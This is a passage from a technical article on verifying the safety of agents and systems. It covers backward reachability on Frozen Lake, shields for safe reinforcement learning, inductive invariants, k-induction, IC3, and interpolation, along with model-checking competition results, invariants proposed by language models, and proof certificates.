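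Computing an upper bound as well solves this. After 100 steps, 16 per cent of games have ended in the hole and 10 per cent are undecided, so the chance of ever falling in lies between 0.16 and 0.26. More rounds bring the two bounds closer together, and the program can stop when the gap is small enough. *Sound Value Iteration* speeds this up by estimating how many of the undecided runs will still reach the unsafe set. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) adds a certificate to the two bounds, so that a separate program can confirm them without repeating the iteration.

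## Working backwards from the unsafe states

A forward search starts from the agent's starting state, while a backward search starts from the unsafe set U and collects the states that can lead into it. In *Backwards Reachability*, Kuwajerwala and Chen (2020) point out that the state right before a crash is unsafe, as is the crash itself. A backward search finds how far back from the crash the unsafe states extend.

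If B(N) stands for the states from which the system can enter U within N steps, the rule is

B(0) = U and B(N + 1) = B(N) ∪ Pre(B(N))

This is the at-most-N computation with Pre in place of Post, and in a finite system it reaches a fixed point for the same reason. The system is safe exactly when the final set contains no initial state.

### Backward search under a fixed policy

On the lake, the goal-seeking policy gives these sets:

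| N | Cells added to the backward set |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 7, 11, 12 (the holes) |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 8, 13 |
| 5 | 4, 14 |
| 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 |
| 10 | none |

The start cell enters the set at N = 6, and the forward search first found a hole at step 6. The two numbers are equal because both are the length of the shortest run from cell 0 to a hole. The program finds that run by starting in cell 0 and repeatedly moving to a successor that entered the set one round earlier, which gives 0, 4, 8, 9, 10, 6, 5.

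A check of cell 0 alone could stop at N = 6, but continuing to the fixed point shows whether each starting cell is safe. For the goal-seeking policy, the final set contains every cell except the goal, so the policy is unsafe from any start except the goal. For the always-up policy, the search adds cells 4, 6, 9, 10 and 13 in the first round and cells 8 and 14 in the second, and then stops. That policy is safe from cells 0, 1, 2, 3 and 15 and unsafe from all the others. Hespanha describes the remaining states as the largest invariant set that avoids U, meaning the largest set of states outside U that no step leaves.

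### Which direction is cheaper

The amount of computation depends mainly on how many states each search collects. Under the always-up policy, the forward search collects 4 cells and the backward search 11. In other systems, the backward search can collect fewer. Suppose a robot moves around a hall of a million cells with one pit, and a fence keeps it from entering the pit from any neighbouring cell. The backward search finds no predecessors outside the pit and finishes after one round, while a forward search may have to list the other 999,999 cells.

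Forward search works well when transitions come from a simulator or a language model, and it avoids the unreachable states that slowed McMillan's backward check of the arbiter. Backward search is more useful when there are many possible starting states or nobody knows the starting state in advance.

A program can also search forwards from the initial states and backwards from the unsafe states until the two sets meet. If every state has ten successors and ten predecessors, a six-step search in one direction may collect about a million states, but two three-step searches collect only about 2,000 in total. On the lake, the three-step sets are {0, 4, 8, 9} going forwards and {5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11, 12} going backwards, and they meet in cell 9. In *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, Mitchell notes that researchers have verified some discrete systems by combining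 the two directions. Mitchell also finds that in continuous systems, numerical errors are more likely to grow in backward computations, especially when forward runs converge.

### Letting the agent choose

So far the policy has been fixed. A designer who has not yet chosen one may want to know from which states any policy at all can keep the agent safe. In each state s the agent picks an action a, and the ice then picks the next state from T(s, a). A state is lost if every action may lead into the bad set:

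B(0) = U and B(N + 1) = B(N) ∪ {s : for every action a, T(s, a) contains a state of B(N)}

With all slips allowed, the lake gives:

| Round | Cells added | Why every command is risky there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | each command may lead to hole 5 or hole 7 |
| 2 | 10 | LEFT may lead to 6, the others to hole 11 |
| 3 | 9 | DOWN may lead to 10, the others to hole 5 |
| 4 | 8, 13 | UP in 8 and RIGHT in 13 may lead to 9, the others to hole 12 |
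| 5 | 4, 14 | in 4, LEFT may lead to 8 and the others to hole 5; in 14, each command may lead to 10 or 13 |
| 6 | none | |

The remaining states, {0, 1, 2, 3, 15}, form the largest set in which the agent can stay safe. In cells 0 to 3 it has to choose UP, because any other command may take it down to the second row. There is only one largest set because if the agent can stay inside either of two sets, it can also stay inside their union. In each state of the union, it can choose an action that keeps it in one of the two sets.

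From a state outside this set, no policy can rule out a fall, though the agent may still avoid one. To reach the goal from cell 0, the agent has to leave the top row through cell 4 or cell 6. Both are outside the set, so an agent that is certain never to fall never reaches the goal.

A program can compute the bad set by counting the actions that remain in each state. Whenever it adds a state to the set, it removes every action that may lead there, then adds any state whose count drops to zero. Cell 10, for example, loses three actions at the start because they may lead to hole 11, and it loses the last one when the program adds cell 6. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) gives the running time as proportional to the number of states times the number of actions.

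The direction of the search matters more here than under a fixed policy. Mitchell proves that any forward or backward set gives the right verdict when all open choices count as hostile. When the agent chooses its actions to stay safe, only the backward at-most set always gives the right verdict. A forward search can fail at cell 6, for example. RIGHT avoids hole 5 and LEFT avoids hole 7, so neither hole is a possible result of all four commands. A forward search that kept only the states the agent cannot avoid would drop both holes and treat cell 6 as safe. The backward exactly-N sets can also mislead, because an agent may avoid being in U at step N by having passed through it earlier.

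Hespanha uses the backward set to design controllers by removing the transitions that lead from the initial states into the set. Because the agent on the lake can slip, it can remove a transition only by giving up every command that might cause it. Removing the transition from cell 0 to cell 4 means giving up LEFT, DOWN and RIGHT in cell 0.

### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

A simpler safeguard applies the step-wise check described earlier to each command the agent gives, and blocks only those that can lead into a hole in one step. This filter lets the goal-seeking policy move the agent through cells 4, 8, 9 and 10 to cell 6, where the filter blocks every command because any of them can lead into a hole.

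In cell 6 the policy already picks one of the two least dangerous commands, so even a filter that falls back on the least dangerous command leaves the chance of falling in at about 0.18.

With a longer lookahead, the agent gets trapped closer to the start. It runs out of allowed commands in cell 10 with two steps of lookahead, in cell 9 with three, in cell 8 with four and in cell 4 with five. Only a filter that looks six steps ahead keeps it in the top row. Other systems may need a lookahead of thousands of steps, and the designer usually can't tell how many without completing the backward computation.

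*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same weakness in probabilistic logic shielding, which needs no complete model of the surroundings but typically looks only one or a few steps ahead. The agent instead chooses among options, which are courses of action lasting several steps, and a trained network estimates the probability that a whole option will end safely. In navigation tasks in LogiCity, a simulated city, training was considerably safer than with the step-by-step version, and task performance was equally good. However, the network's estimate can be wrong, so it does not provide the guarantee that a full backward computation does.

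### Shields

An agent that learns by trial and error will try dangerous actions. A shield is a program that uses the largest safe set to block these actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for reinforcement learning, building on earlier shields for other systems.

The designer supplies a safety rule, written as a monitor like the earlier one for approving messages, and a model of the surroundings. The model can be coarse as long as it includes everything that can really happen. The program combines the monitor with the model and computes the largest safe set of the combined system. In each state, it then allows exactly those actions whose possible outcomes all stay inside that set.

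The shield can act before or after the agent's decision. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield works even with a finished policy that was trained without a shield. When the shield replaces an action during training, the designer can either penalize the agent for the action it chose or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Neither option guarantees that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

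Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out at all times. After each switch, the valve must stay in its new setting for at least three seconds. The combined system has 602 states. The resulting shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve can close again. A filter that checked only one second ahead would let the valve open at 95 litres, and the tank could then overflow before the valve could close.

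The method also assumes that the shield has access to the current state. Cano Córdoba extends it to observations that arrive late. The shield then allows an action only if it is safe in every state the system could have reached in the meantime. The shield stores the agent's latest actions to narrow down these states, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the length of the delay.

### Experiments with shields

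Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five tasks, using a desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory:

| Task | Safety rule | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | no crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s |
| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | no crashes | 0.6 s |
| Car driving around a block | no contact with walls | 2 s |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | surface before the oxygen runs out, but not needlessly early | not reported |
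| Water tank | no overflow, no running dry, no rapid switching | under 1 s |

The shielded agents kept to the rules and earned at least as much reward as the unshielded ones. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In most tasks the shield also sped up learning, partly because the agent could learn about both the action it chose and the one that replaced it. In Seaquest the score was about the same with and without the shield. The shield's setup also mattered. In the larger grid, the only agent to find the best path ranked three actions for the shield to choose from and received no penalty when the shield overruled it.

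Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested shields on a task similar to Frozen Lake. The agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava and has a 0.1 chance of sliding north or south, depending on the tilt of the tile. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for falling into the lava. They trained agents five times with a shield that allowed actions with a risk of up to 0.01, five times with one that allowed up to 0.001, and five times without a shield. With either shield, the agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. Agents without a shield eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept falling in throughout training.

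In a second task, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The shield tolerated no risk and assumed the opponent might make the worst possible move. Shielded agents soon learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, while unshielded agents never learned to avoid the opponent and their rewards stayed low.

These experiments show that a shield can make learning safer and faster, but the conditions were favourable. Pranger and Könighofer's software generates an exact model from the simulated environment, and both of the 2017 grid worlds also had exact models. In a real system, the model may be missing a transition, and the guarantees of Alshiekh and colleagues' shield no longer hold once the environment does something that the model rules out. Pranger and Könighofer also plan to add symbolic methods to their software, which can handle only small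 models because it lists states one by one.

### The objection that shields are too restrictive

A shield that guarantees safety with certainty blocks every action that could lead to harm, however unlikely. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that this may rule out most actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes such guarantees as often too conservative. The objection is justified on the lake, where the shield makes the task impossible.

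One reply is that the restriction comes from the requirement, not the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the agent would then risk breaking the rule whatever it did next. A more lenient shield therefore could not guarantee safety. A more accurate model, however, can let the shield allow more actions. If the lake's ice were not slippery, the agent could stay safe in all 12 cells outside the holes, but a shield built from a model that included slips would needlessly confine it to the top row.

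Another reply is that safety and success often do not conflict. The 2017 experiments support this, but only for tasks where the agent could do well without risk.

Many researchers have instead designed shields that allow a small risk. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the chance of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows the actions whose risk is at most a chosen threshold. If there are none, it allows the least risky ones. On the lake, an agent that behaves as safely as possible has these chances of falling in:

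| Cell | Lowest possible chance of falling in |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 15 | 0 |
| 4, 14 | 1/28, or 0.036 |
| 8, 13 | 2/28, or 0.071 |
| 9 | 3/28, or 0.107 |
| 10 | 5/28, or 0.179 |
| 6 | 11/28, or 0.393 |

In cell 0, LEFT leads to cell 4 with probability 1/3, so its risk is 1/3 · 1/28 = 1/84, or about 0.012. With a threshold of 0.01, the shield allows only UP there, and the agent never leaves the top row. With a threshold of 0.02, the shield allows LEFT. In every other cell, the goal-seeking policy already chooses a least risky command, so this shield never interferes with it, and the agent falls in with probability 0.176, almost nine times the threshold.

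The threshold limits each decision separately, on the assumption that the agent will play safe from then on. But the goal-seeking policy sets out again whenever it gets back to the top row, so the small risks add up. Cano Córdoba constructs an example in which a shield with a similar rule allows an action however often the agent repeats it, and the chance of harm can get arbitrarily close to 1. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also warns that an earlier shield of this general kind may violate safety in practice.

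A shield can limit the total risk if it takes the history into account. Suppose the agent on the lake goes down to cell 4 and then always uses the least risky command until the trip ends. It falls in with probability 1/28, reaches the goal with probability 1/6 and otherwise returns to the top row. To keep the total chance of falling in to at most 10 per cent, a shield that counts trips can allow three and then permit only UP. The agent then reaches the goal in about 41 per cent of games and falls in during 8.7 per cent. A fourth trip would raise the chance of falling in to 10.5 per cent.

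Heck and colleagues prove that no shield, even one with memory, can guarantee a limit on the total risk and also allow every policy within that limit. Their argument applies when, for example, a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe exit and a deadly one, and the permitted chance of death is 0.5. A policy that takes the deadly exit in only one room is acceptable, whichever room it is. But the shield observes only the room the agent is in, not what the agent would have done in the other. If it allows both deadly exits, it also allows a policy that always dies. So it must block at least one of them, which also blocks an acceptable policy.

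Heck and colleagues compare several compromises. A shield based on worst-case assumptions about what the agent would do elsewhere keeps the guarantee, but in their experiments it allowed the same actions as a shield that requires certainty. A shield based on best-case assumptions blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its guarantee is weaker. Heck and colleagues also build shields step by step from records of what an agent has done, adding permissions only where the total risk stays within the limit. These shields were safe and allowed significantly more than the alternatives, although they can need many records.

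Every risk calculation of this kind needs the transition probabilities, which designers often do not know. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that designers know which transitions are possible. It estimates the probabilities while the agent learns and keeps updating the shield. *ProSh* (2025) uses no model and adds a risk budget to the state. Its guarantee depends on how accurately a trained network estimates the danger, and its theory covers only deterministic environments, which excludes those with slippery ice.

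## Proving safety without listing the reachable states

Forward and backward search both expand a set of states until it stops growing. For many systems, that set is too large to list and its decision diagram is too large to build. A safety proof can instead use any set that contains every initial state, contains no unsafe state, and has no transitions leading out of it, even if some of its states are unreachable. Every run starts in such a set and stays there, so no run reaches an unsafe state.

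### Inductive invariants

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains the initial states and that no step leaves. The reachable set is the smallest one, because any inductive invariant must contain the initial states, their successors, the successors of those, and so on. The set of all states is also an inductive invariant, but it proves nothing if some states are unsafe. An inductive invariant that avoids U exists exactly when the system is safe, because the reachable set is itself an inductive invariant and every other one contains it.

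Under the always-up policy on the lake, the agent can reach only cells 0 to 3. Exactly two inductive invariants contain no hole: {0, 1, 2, 3} and {0, 1, 2, 3, 15}. The larger one adds the goal, cell 15, and is the set of safe starting cells that the backward search found.

An invariant can have a short description even when the reachable set is huge or infinite. Forward search never finishes on the counter that goes up from 0 and has −1 as its unsafe value, but the invariant "the counter is at least 0" proves it safe. The starting value satisfies the invariant, adding 1 preserves it, and −1 violates it.

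In general, a candidate Inv has to meet three conditions, where ⇒ means "implies":

- I(x) ⇒ Inv(x), so every initial state is in the set
- Inv(x) ∧ T(x, x′) ⇒ Inv(x′), so no step leaves the set
- Inv(x) ⇒ ¬U(x), so the set contains no unsafe state

A SAT solver checks each condition by searching for an exception. No condition involves more than one step, so the formulas stay short however long the system runs. Finding the invariant is the hard part. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* that this often takes experts weeks or months for distributed protocols, which are the rules several computers use to coordinate.

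### k-induction

The obvious candidate is the safety requirement itself, which on the lake is "the agent is not in a hole". The start cell satisfies it, but an agent in cell 4 can slip to the right into cell 5, which is a hole. The agent never reaches cell 4 under the always-up policy, but the condition covers every cell outside the holes, reachable or not. Cell 4 is a counterexample to induction, meaning a state that satisfies the claim but has a successor that does not. If the claim is true of all reachable states, every counterexample to induction is unreachable.

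k-induction gets around some of these states by looking at longer stretches of behaviour. Let a path be a sequence of states that follows transitions but may start anywhere. The method proves a claim P in two parts:

- **Base case:** P holds in every state that the system can reach in at most k − 1 steps.
- **Step case:** on every path of k + 1 states, if P holds in the first k states, it also holds in the last.

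The base case is an ordinary bounded check, and the step case uses the same unrolled formula without the condition on the initial state. Suppose both hold and some run still violates P. The first violation must come at step k or later, because the base case covers the earlier steps. The k states just before that violation all satisfy P, which contradicts the step case.

On the lake this fails for every k, because an agent in cell 4 can bump into the wall any number of times before it slips into the hole. The usual remedy is to require the states on the path to be different. This loses nothing, since a shortest run to a hole never repeats a state. The results for the always-up policy are then:

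| Claim | k | Path that breaks the step case |
|---|---|---|
| Not in a hole | 1 | 4, 5 |
| Not in a hole | 2 | 8, 4, 5 |
| Not in a hole | 3 | 9, 8, 4, 5 |
| Not in a hole | 4 | 10, 9, 8, 4, 5 |
| Not in a hole | 5 | 14, 10, 9, 8, 4, 5 |
| Not in a hole | 6 | 13, 14, 10, 9, 8, 4, 5 |
| Not in a hole | 7 | none, so the proof succeeds |
| In the top row | 1 | none, so the proof succeeds |

The proof succeeds at k = 7 because only seven cells outside the holes can lead to a fall: 4, 6, 8, 9, 10, 13 and 14. A path through seven different cells would have to use them all. But the agent cannot move from either cell 4 or cell 6 to any other cell on the list, so both would have to come last, which is impossible.

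The stronger claim, "in the top row", is easier to prove than the weaker one. So when an induction fails, we can either raise k or strengthen the claim. Raising k needs no insight, and if the states on each path must be distinct, it eventually works in any safe finite system. But the unreachable part of a large system may contain paths of millions of distinct states, and k has to exceed the length of the longest one that leads to an unsafe state.

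### IC3

In 2011, Aaron Bradley published IC3, also called property-directed reachability (PDR), which strengthens the claim automatically. It uses a SAT solver to answer many small questions about single steps instead of unrolling the transition relation over many steps.

The program keeps a sequence of sets called frames, F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, each stored as a list of clauses. *IC3-Evolve* (Miao, Hu et al., 2026) lists the conditions that the frames always satisfy. F₀ is the set of initial states, each frame contains the one before it, every successor of a state in one frame lies in the next, and no frame contains an unsafe state. Fₖ therefore contains every state reachable in at most k steps. It may also contain unreachable states, so it over-approximates the at-most-k set.

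After checking that the initial states and their successors are safe, the program starts with F₁ as the set of all safe states and works as follows:

1. Ask the solver for a state in the last frame that has an unsafe successor. If there is none, go to step 4.
2. Look for a predecessor of that state in the frame before, then for a predecessor of the predecessor one frame further back, and so on. If this chain reaches an initial state, it gives a counterexample.
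3. If the chain stops earlier, its last state is unreachable within that number of steps. Find a clause that excludes it, generalise the clause so that it excludes as many other states as possible, and add it to that state's frame and the frames before it, apart from F₀. Return to step 1.
4. Add a new frame containing all safe states, and copy into it every clause that still holds after one more step. If two neighbouring frames are now equal, stop, because that frame is an inductive invariant. Otherwise return to step 1.

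To run this on the lake under the always-up policy, let r1 and r0 be the two bits of the row number, called a and b in the earlier formulas. Row 1 has r1 = 0 and r0 = 1, and row 2 has r1 = 1 and r0 = 0.

| Cell in F₁ with a hole as successor | Clause added | F₁ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (at the start) | | all 12 cells outside the holes |
| 4 | r0 = 0 | {0, 1, 2, 3, 8, 9, 10} |
| 9 | r1 = 0 | {0, 1, 2, 3} |
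| none | | {0, 1, 2, 3} |

Cell 4 has no predecessor in F₀ = {0}, so IC3 can block it. The clause that excludes only cell 4 requires that r1 = 1, r0 = 0, or either column bit is 1. IC3 drops parts of the clause as long as what remains holds in the start cell and after one step from F₀. One step from cell 0 leads to cell 0 or 1, both in row 0, so "r0 = 0" is enough. This shorter clause excludes all eight cells in rows 1 and 3. Similarly, the clause for cell 9 shrinks to "r1 = 0".

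No cell in F₁ now has a hole as a successor, so the program adds F₂. Every step from the top row ends in the top row, so the program copies both clauses to F₂. F₁ and F₂ are now equal, which completes the proof with the invariant "r1 = 0 and r0 = 0".

A different answer from the solver could have made the proof longer. After the first clause, the solver could have returned cell 10 instead of cell 9, since cell 10 is also next to a hole. IC3 could then have generalised the clause to "the agent is in column 0 or 1". That is true after one step but not after two, when the agent may be in cell 2. The clause would have stayed in F₁, and the program would have needed a third frame to finish.

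Under the goal-seeking policy, the program finds the counterexample when it gets to F₅. That frame contains cell 6, which has a hole as a successor. The chain of predecessors goes back from cell 6 through cells 10, 9, 8 and 4 to cell 0.

The program must choose which state to handle next and which parts of a clause to drop. These choices largely determine how long it takes, but they do not affect whether the answer is right, since the solver checks every clause. Miao and colleagues describe the choices as tightly connected, so that a change that helps on one group of problems easily slows the program down on another.

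### Interpolation

McMillan brought interpolation to model checking in 2003, eight years before IC3. The method derives an over-approximation of Post(S) from a bounded check that finds no counterexample. The program checks whether a path of at most k steps from S reaches an unsafe state. If the solver proves that no such path exists, its refutation combines clauses about the first step with clauses about the remaining steps. The two groups share only the variables of the state after the first step. The program can extract from the refutation a formula over these variables alone, called an interpolant. The interpolant is true for every successor of S and false for every state from which the system could reach U in the remaining k − 1 steps.

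The program adds the interpolant's states to S and repeats the check. If a round adds no new states, S is an inductive invariant that contains no unsafe states. If a later check finds a path to U, the path may start in a state that the system never enters, so the program restarts with a larger k.

For the always-up policy with k = 1, the interpolant must contain cells 0 and 1 and leave out the holes. It could be {0, 1, 8, 9}, in which case cell 9 would cause a false alarm in the next check. With k = 3, the interpolant must also leave out every cell from which the agent can fall within two moves. It can then contain only cells from {0, 1, 2, 3, 15}, and the proof succeeds whichever interpolant the refutation gives.

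### Which method solves most problems

*CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) states that IC3 has scaled better on hardware than k-induction and interpolation. rIC3's win in the 2025 hardware competition is consistent with this. The table shows how many of the 330 safety problems each of the five best competitors solved within the one-hour limit. The last column counts the answers that an independent checker confirmed.

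| Program | Proved safe | Counterexamples | Total | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rIC3 | 175 | 99 | 274 | 274 |
| rIC3-multi | 170 | 101 | 271 | 266 |
| SuperCAR | 158 | 97 | 255 | 255 |
| aIC3 | 169 | 81 | 250 | 248 |
| AVY | 162 | 83 | 245 | 226 |

AVY combines IC3 with interpolation. rIC3 runs other methods alongside IC3, so its total does not measure IC3 alone. rIC3 won but was not usually the fastest. In Preiner and colleagues' results, it had the shortest time on 44 problems, compared with 130 for aIC3. There were 46 problems that none of the programs solved.

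The ranking changes with the type of problem. rIC3 did not take part in the track for circuits with arrays, such as large memories. Pono, which relies on SMT solvers, won that track by solving 165 of 310 problems, including 45 that no other program solved. AVR came second with 114.

The ranking of IC3 programs can also change with the source of the problems. Miao and colleagues gave several of these programs half an hour for each of 302 problems from industry. rIC3 solved 182, the older checker ABC 185, and Bradley's reference implementation 187. rIC3 ran with a different SAT solver from its usual one, so this was not the version used in competition. Still, a program that leads on public problems evidently may not lead on a company's own designs. Switching to a newer SAT solver also raised the reference implementation's score from 75 to 85 on a set of 100 competition problems.

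### Invariants proposed by neural networks and language models

A solver checks every candidate, so the candidates can come from an unreliable source. A wrong candidate wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof.

Proposed invariants are most useful when they are hard to express in IC3's clauses. Su and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds three numbers, a, b and c, in two ways. One pair of registers stores a + b and c, another pair stores a + c and b, and the next step adds up each pair. The circuit is correct if the two totals are always equal. The invariant is that the two pairs have equal sums, but IC3 must express this in clauses about single bits. The lowest bit alone takes eight clauses, and the number of clauses grows exponentially with the number of bits per register. A language model can read the circuit's source code and propose the equation itself.

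In CIll, a language model proposes additional claims about the circuit, and a bounded check discards those that fail within a few steps. CIll then tries to prove the remaining claims with IC3, and with k-induction if IC3 fails. If both fail, the language model revises its claims using a counterexample to induction, and the checks run again.

Su and colleagues tested the loop with ChatGPT-5.2 on three RISC-V processor designs. Of 222 checks, 76 were still open after runs of two configurations of rIC3 and the checker AVR, each with a limit of five hours per check. The loop proved 43 of these, although one took about six hours. The 43 include every open check for the processors NERV and PicoRV32, but the checks replace multiplication and division with simpler operations. The loop failed with real 32-bit multiplication. It also failed on all 33 open checks for SERV, a processor that handles one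 bit at a time. An error in SERV may take nearly 100 steps to appear, so the bounded check fails to reject many wrong claims.

Proofs for similar instructions can share claims. The proof for PicoRV32's instruction for adding a constant took about two hours from scratch, but 20 minutes when it started from the claims for ordinary addition, with the variable names adapted by hand.

Asking a language model for an invariant one clause at a time works better than asking for the whole invariant at once. Cao and colleagues compared the two approaches on 29 distributed protocols, mostly with a ten-minute limit. Claude Opus 4.6 on its own, with feedback after each failed attempt, solved 23. The same model solved all 29 inside an IC3 loop, where the solver gives the model one bad state and the model proposes clauses to exclude it. The weaker Gemini 3 Flash solved 27 inside the loop. IC3PO, the best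 of the earlier programs they tested, solved 26 and was often faster on those.

Two-phase commit, a protocol in which several computers decide together whether to carry out a transaction, shows where the difference comes from. On its own, the model failed in all 44 attempts. Its candidates contained many correct clauses, but repeatedly included the false claim that an abort signal implies that some computer has not voted yes. All of them may vote yes and one may then crash. Each candidate combined 13 to 26 clauses, and the solver's feedback showed that the combination failed, but not which clause was at fault. In the IC3 loop, the solver tested each clause separately, and the proof took 171 seconds and two calls to the model.

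Cao and colleagues searched for invariants on versions of the protocols with a fixed number of computers. A proof for three computers does not cover four, so they used a proof assistant to show that each invariant holds for any number of them. AI agents wrote most of these proofs.

Language models' proposals are often wrong. In *Large Lemma Miners* (Peled, Kroening and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 proposed 8,090 claims about circuits over several rounds of feedback. About 74 per cent of them held for the first 30 steps, and 39 per cent were inductive on their own. This was enough to prove 84 of 109 properties. Claude 4.7 Opus proved 94, and the six models tested proved 98 together. Most of the designs are small, and some of the examples may have been in the models' training data, although Peled and colleagues know of no published invariants for the hardware designs.

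They also compared the models with conventional tools on 31 problems chosen mainly because at least one tool struggled with them. Within an hour per problem, the results were:

| Method | Solved out of 31 |
|---|---|
| Language models with a solver | 27 |
| JasperGold (commercial) | 25 |
| VC Formal (commercial) | 13 |
| rIC3 | 13 |

The comparison favours the language models because their figure takes the best result from all six models and several prompting methods. Between them, the three conventional tools solved 30 of the 31 problems. rIC3 failed on 17 of the 20 counter problems, most of which the language models solved in under half a minute. On buffers and small memories, rIC3 needed less than a tenth of a second, while the language models took between 23 seconds and 7 minutes or ran out of time. Running both rIC3 and the language models is therefore better than choosing one.

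It is less clear what feedback the models need. Peled and colleagues found that showing the models counterexamples made the results worse, possibly because the messages became much longer. Counterexamples guide the whole search in CIll, but CIll first removes the values irrelevant to the failure, and the model then chooses which signals to look up. The length of the feedback may therefore matter more than whether it includes a counterexample.

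The same division of labour works for software. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes an invariant for a program loop and an SMT solver checks that it holds at the start, is preserved by each pass and implies the desired result. Smaller neural networks can also help IC3 directly, as in *LeGend* (2026), which trains one to predict which clauses will be useful. Earlier systems of this kind analysed the circuit again for every candidate clause. LeGend computes a numerical description of each memory element beforehand and predicts a clause's usefulness from the descriptions of the elements in it, so each prediction takes little computation.

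### Proof certificates

A model checker is a complicated program and may contain errors, so its verdict alone is weak evidence. A certificate lets another program check the verdict. For an unsafe system the certificate is a counterexample, which a simulator can replay. For a safe system it is an inductive invariant, which a SAT solver can test against the three conditions given earlier. For the always-up policy the certificate is "r1 = 0 and r0 = 0", and the three queries are:

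| Query to the solver | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the start cell outside the top row? | no |
| Can a step lead out of the top row? | no |
| Is there a hole in the top row? | no |

Anyone who accepts the model of the lake can now accept the proof without trusting the program that found it. They only need to trust the solver and the short program that writes the queries.

Not every proof comes with a suitable invariant. k-induction proves "not in a hole" at k = 7, but that claim would fail the second query because of cell 4. Many checkers also simplify a circuit before analysing it, so their invariant describes a different circuit. The hardware competition therefore uses a more general format, described in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The checker outputs a second circuit with its own safety claim. This circuit may leave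 out parts of the original or add new ones, such as a memory of recent states. Verifying it takes five solver queries instead of three. Three establish that the second circuit can reproduce every run of the original and that its safety claim implies the original circuit's. The other two establish that the second circuit's claim holds initially and that no step breaks it.

The competition made certificates compulsory in 2024 for the track whose problems describe circuits bit by bit. Checking all of rIC3's results added only 34 per cent to its total running time, and more than 80 per cent of the safety certificates were less than twice the size of the original circuit. Even a very large certificate can be easy to check. SuperCAR produced one with over seven million gates for a circuit with fewer than 2,000, and checking it took less time than finding it.

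The checks also found that 44 of the 1,536 certificates from the 2024 competition were wrong. SuperCAR produced 20 of these, all supposed counterexamples, and eight of them concerned circuits that other programs had proved safe. Every participating program had at first produced invalid certificates in a round of testing before the event, and these 44 errors remained after it. Preiner and colleagues report that in 2025 the checkers rejected 9 of 992 safety certificates and 23 of 833 counterexamples in the bit-level tracks.

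Certificates become more important when language models write the model checker. Miao and colleagues had GPT-5-Codex revise Bradley's reference implementation of IC3 over 200 rounds, keeping a change only if it improved performance and every certificate passed. The final program solved 94 of 100 competition problems not used in the revisions, while the original with the same SAT solver solved 85. On the industrial problems, it solved 225 instead of 198. In one round, the language model proposed a new way of cleaning up clauses that appeared to solve nine more problems. The certificate check showed that some of the revised checker's answers were invalid, and the system rejected the change. If the system had counted only solved problems, it would have based all later versions on the faulty one.

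## Neural network policies and continuous states

Frozen Lake is already divided into 16 cells. An aircraft's altitude and climb rate vary continuously, so the modeller has to divide their ranges into cells, each containing infinitely many states. The policy may also be a neural network, which calculates its action through thousands of multiplications and additions. Running the network gives its action in one state, but a proof must cover its actions in every state of a cell.

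Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, turn such a system into a finite transition system in four steps:

1. Divide the state space into finitely many cells, usually boxes.
2. For each cell, use a network verifier to find every action that the policy may choose somewhere in the cell.
3. For each of these actions, compute a region that contains every state the system could enter next, and add a transition to every cell that the region touches.
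4. Treat a cell as initial if it touches the initial states and as unsafe if it touches U. Then compute the reachable cells as usual.

If the system can leave the grid, one extra cell must represent everything outside it. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, make this cell absorbing and count entering it as a failure.

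### An agent on a line

Suppose an agent's position x is a number in [0, 2). If x is below 0.5, the agent moves 0.5 to the right, and otherwise it stays where it is. It starts somewhere in [0, 1) and must never enter [1, 2). The agent is safe because any move from below 0.5 ends in [0.5, 1), where it stays.

| Cell | Possible actions | Next states | Cells touched |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1) | move, stop | [0.5, 1.5) or [0, 1) | [0, 1) and [1, 2) |
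| After the split: [0, 0.5) | move | [0.5, 1) | [0.5, 1) |
| After the split: [0.5, 1) | stop | [0.5, 1) | [0.5, 1) |

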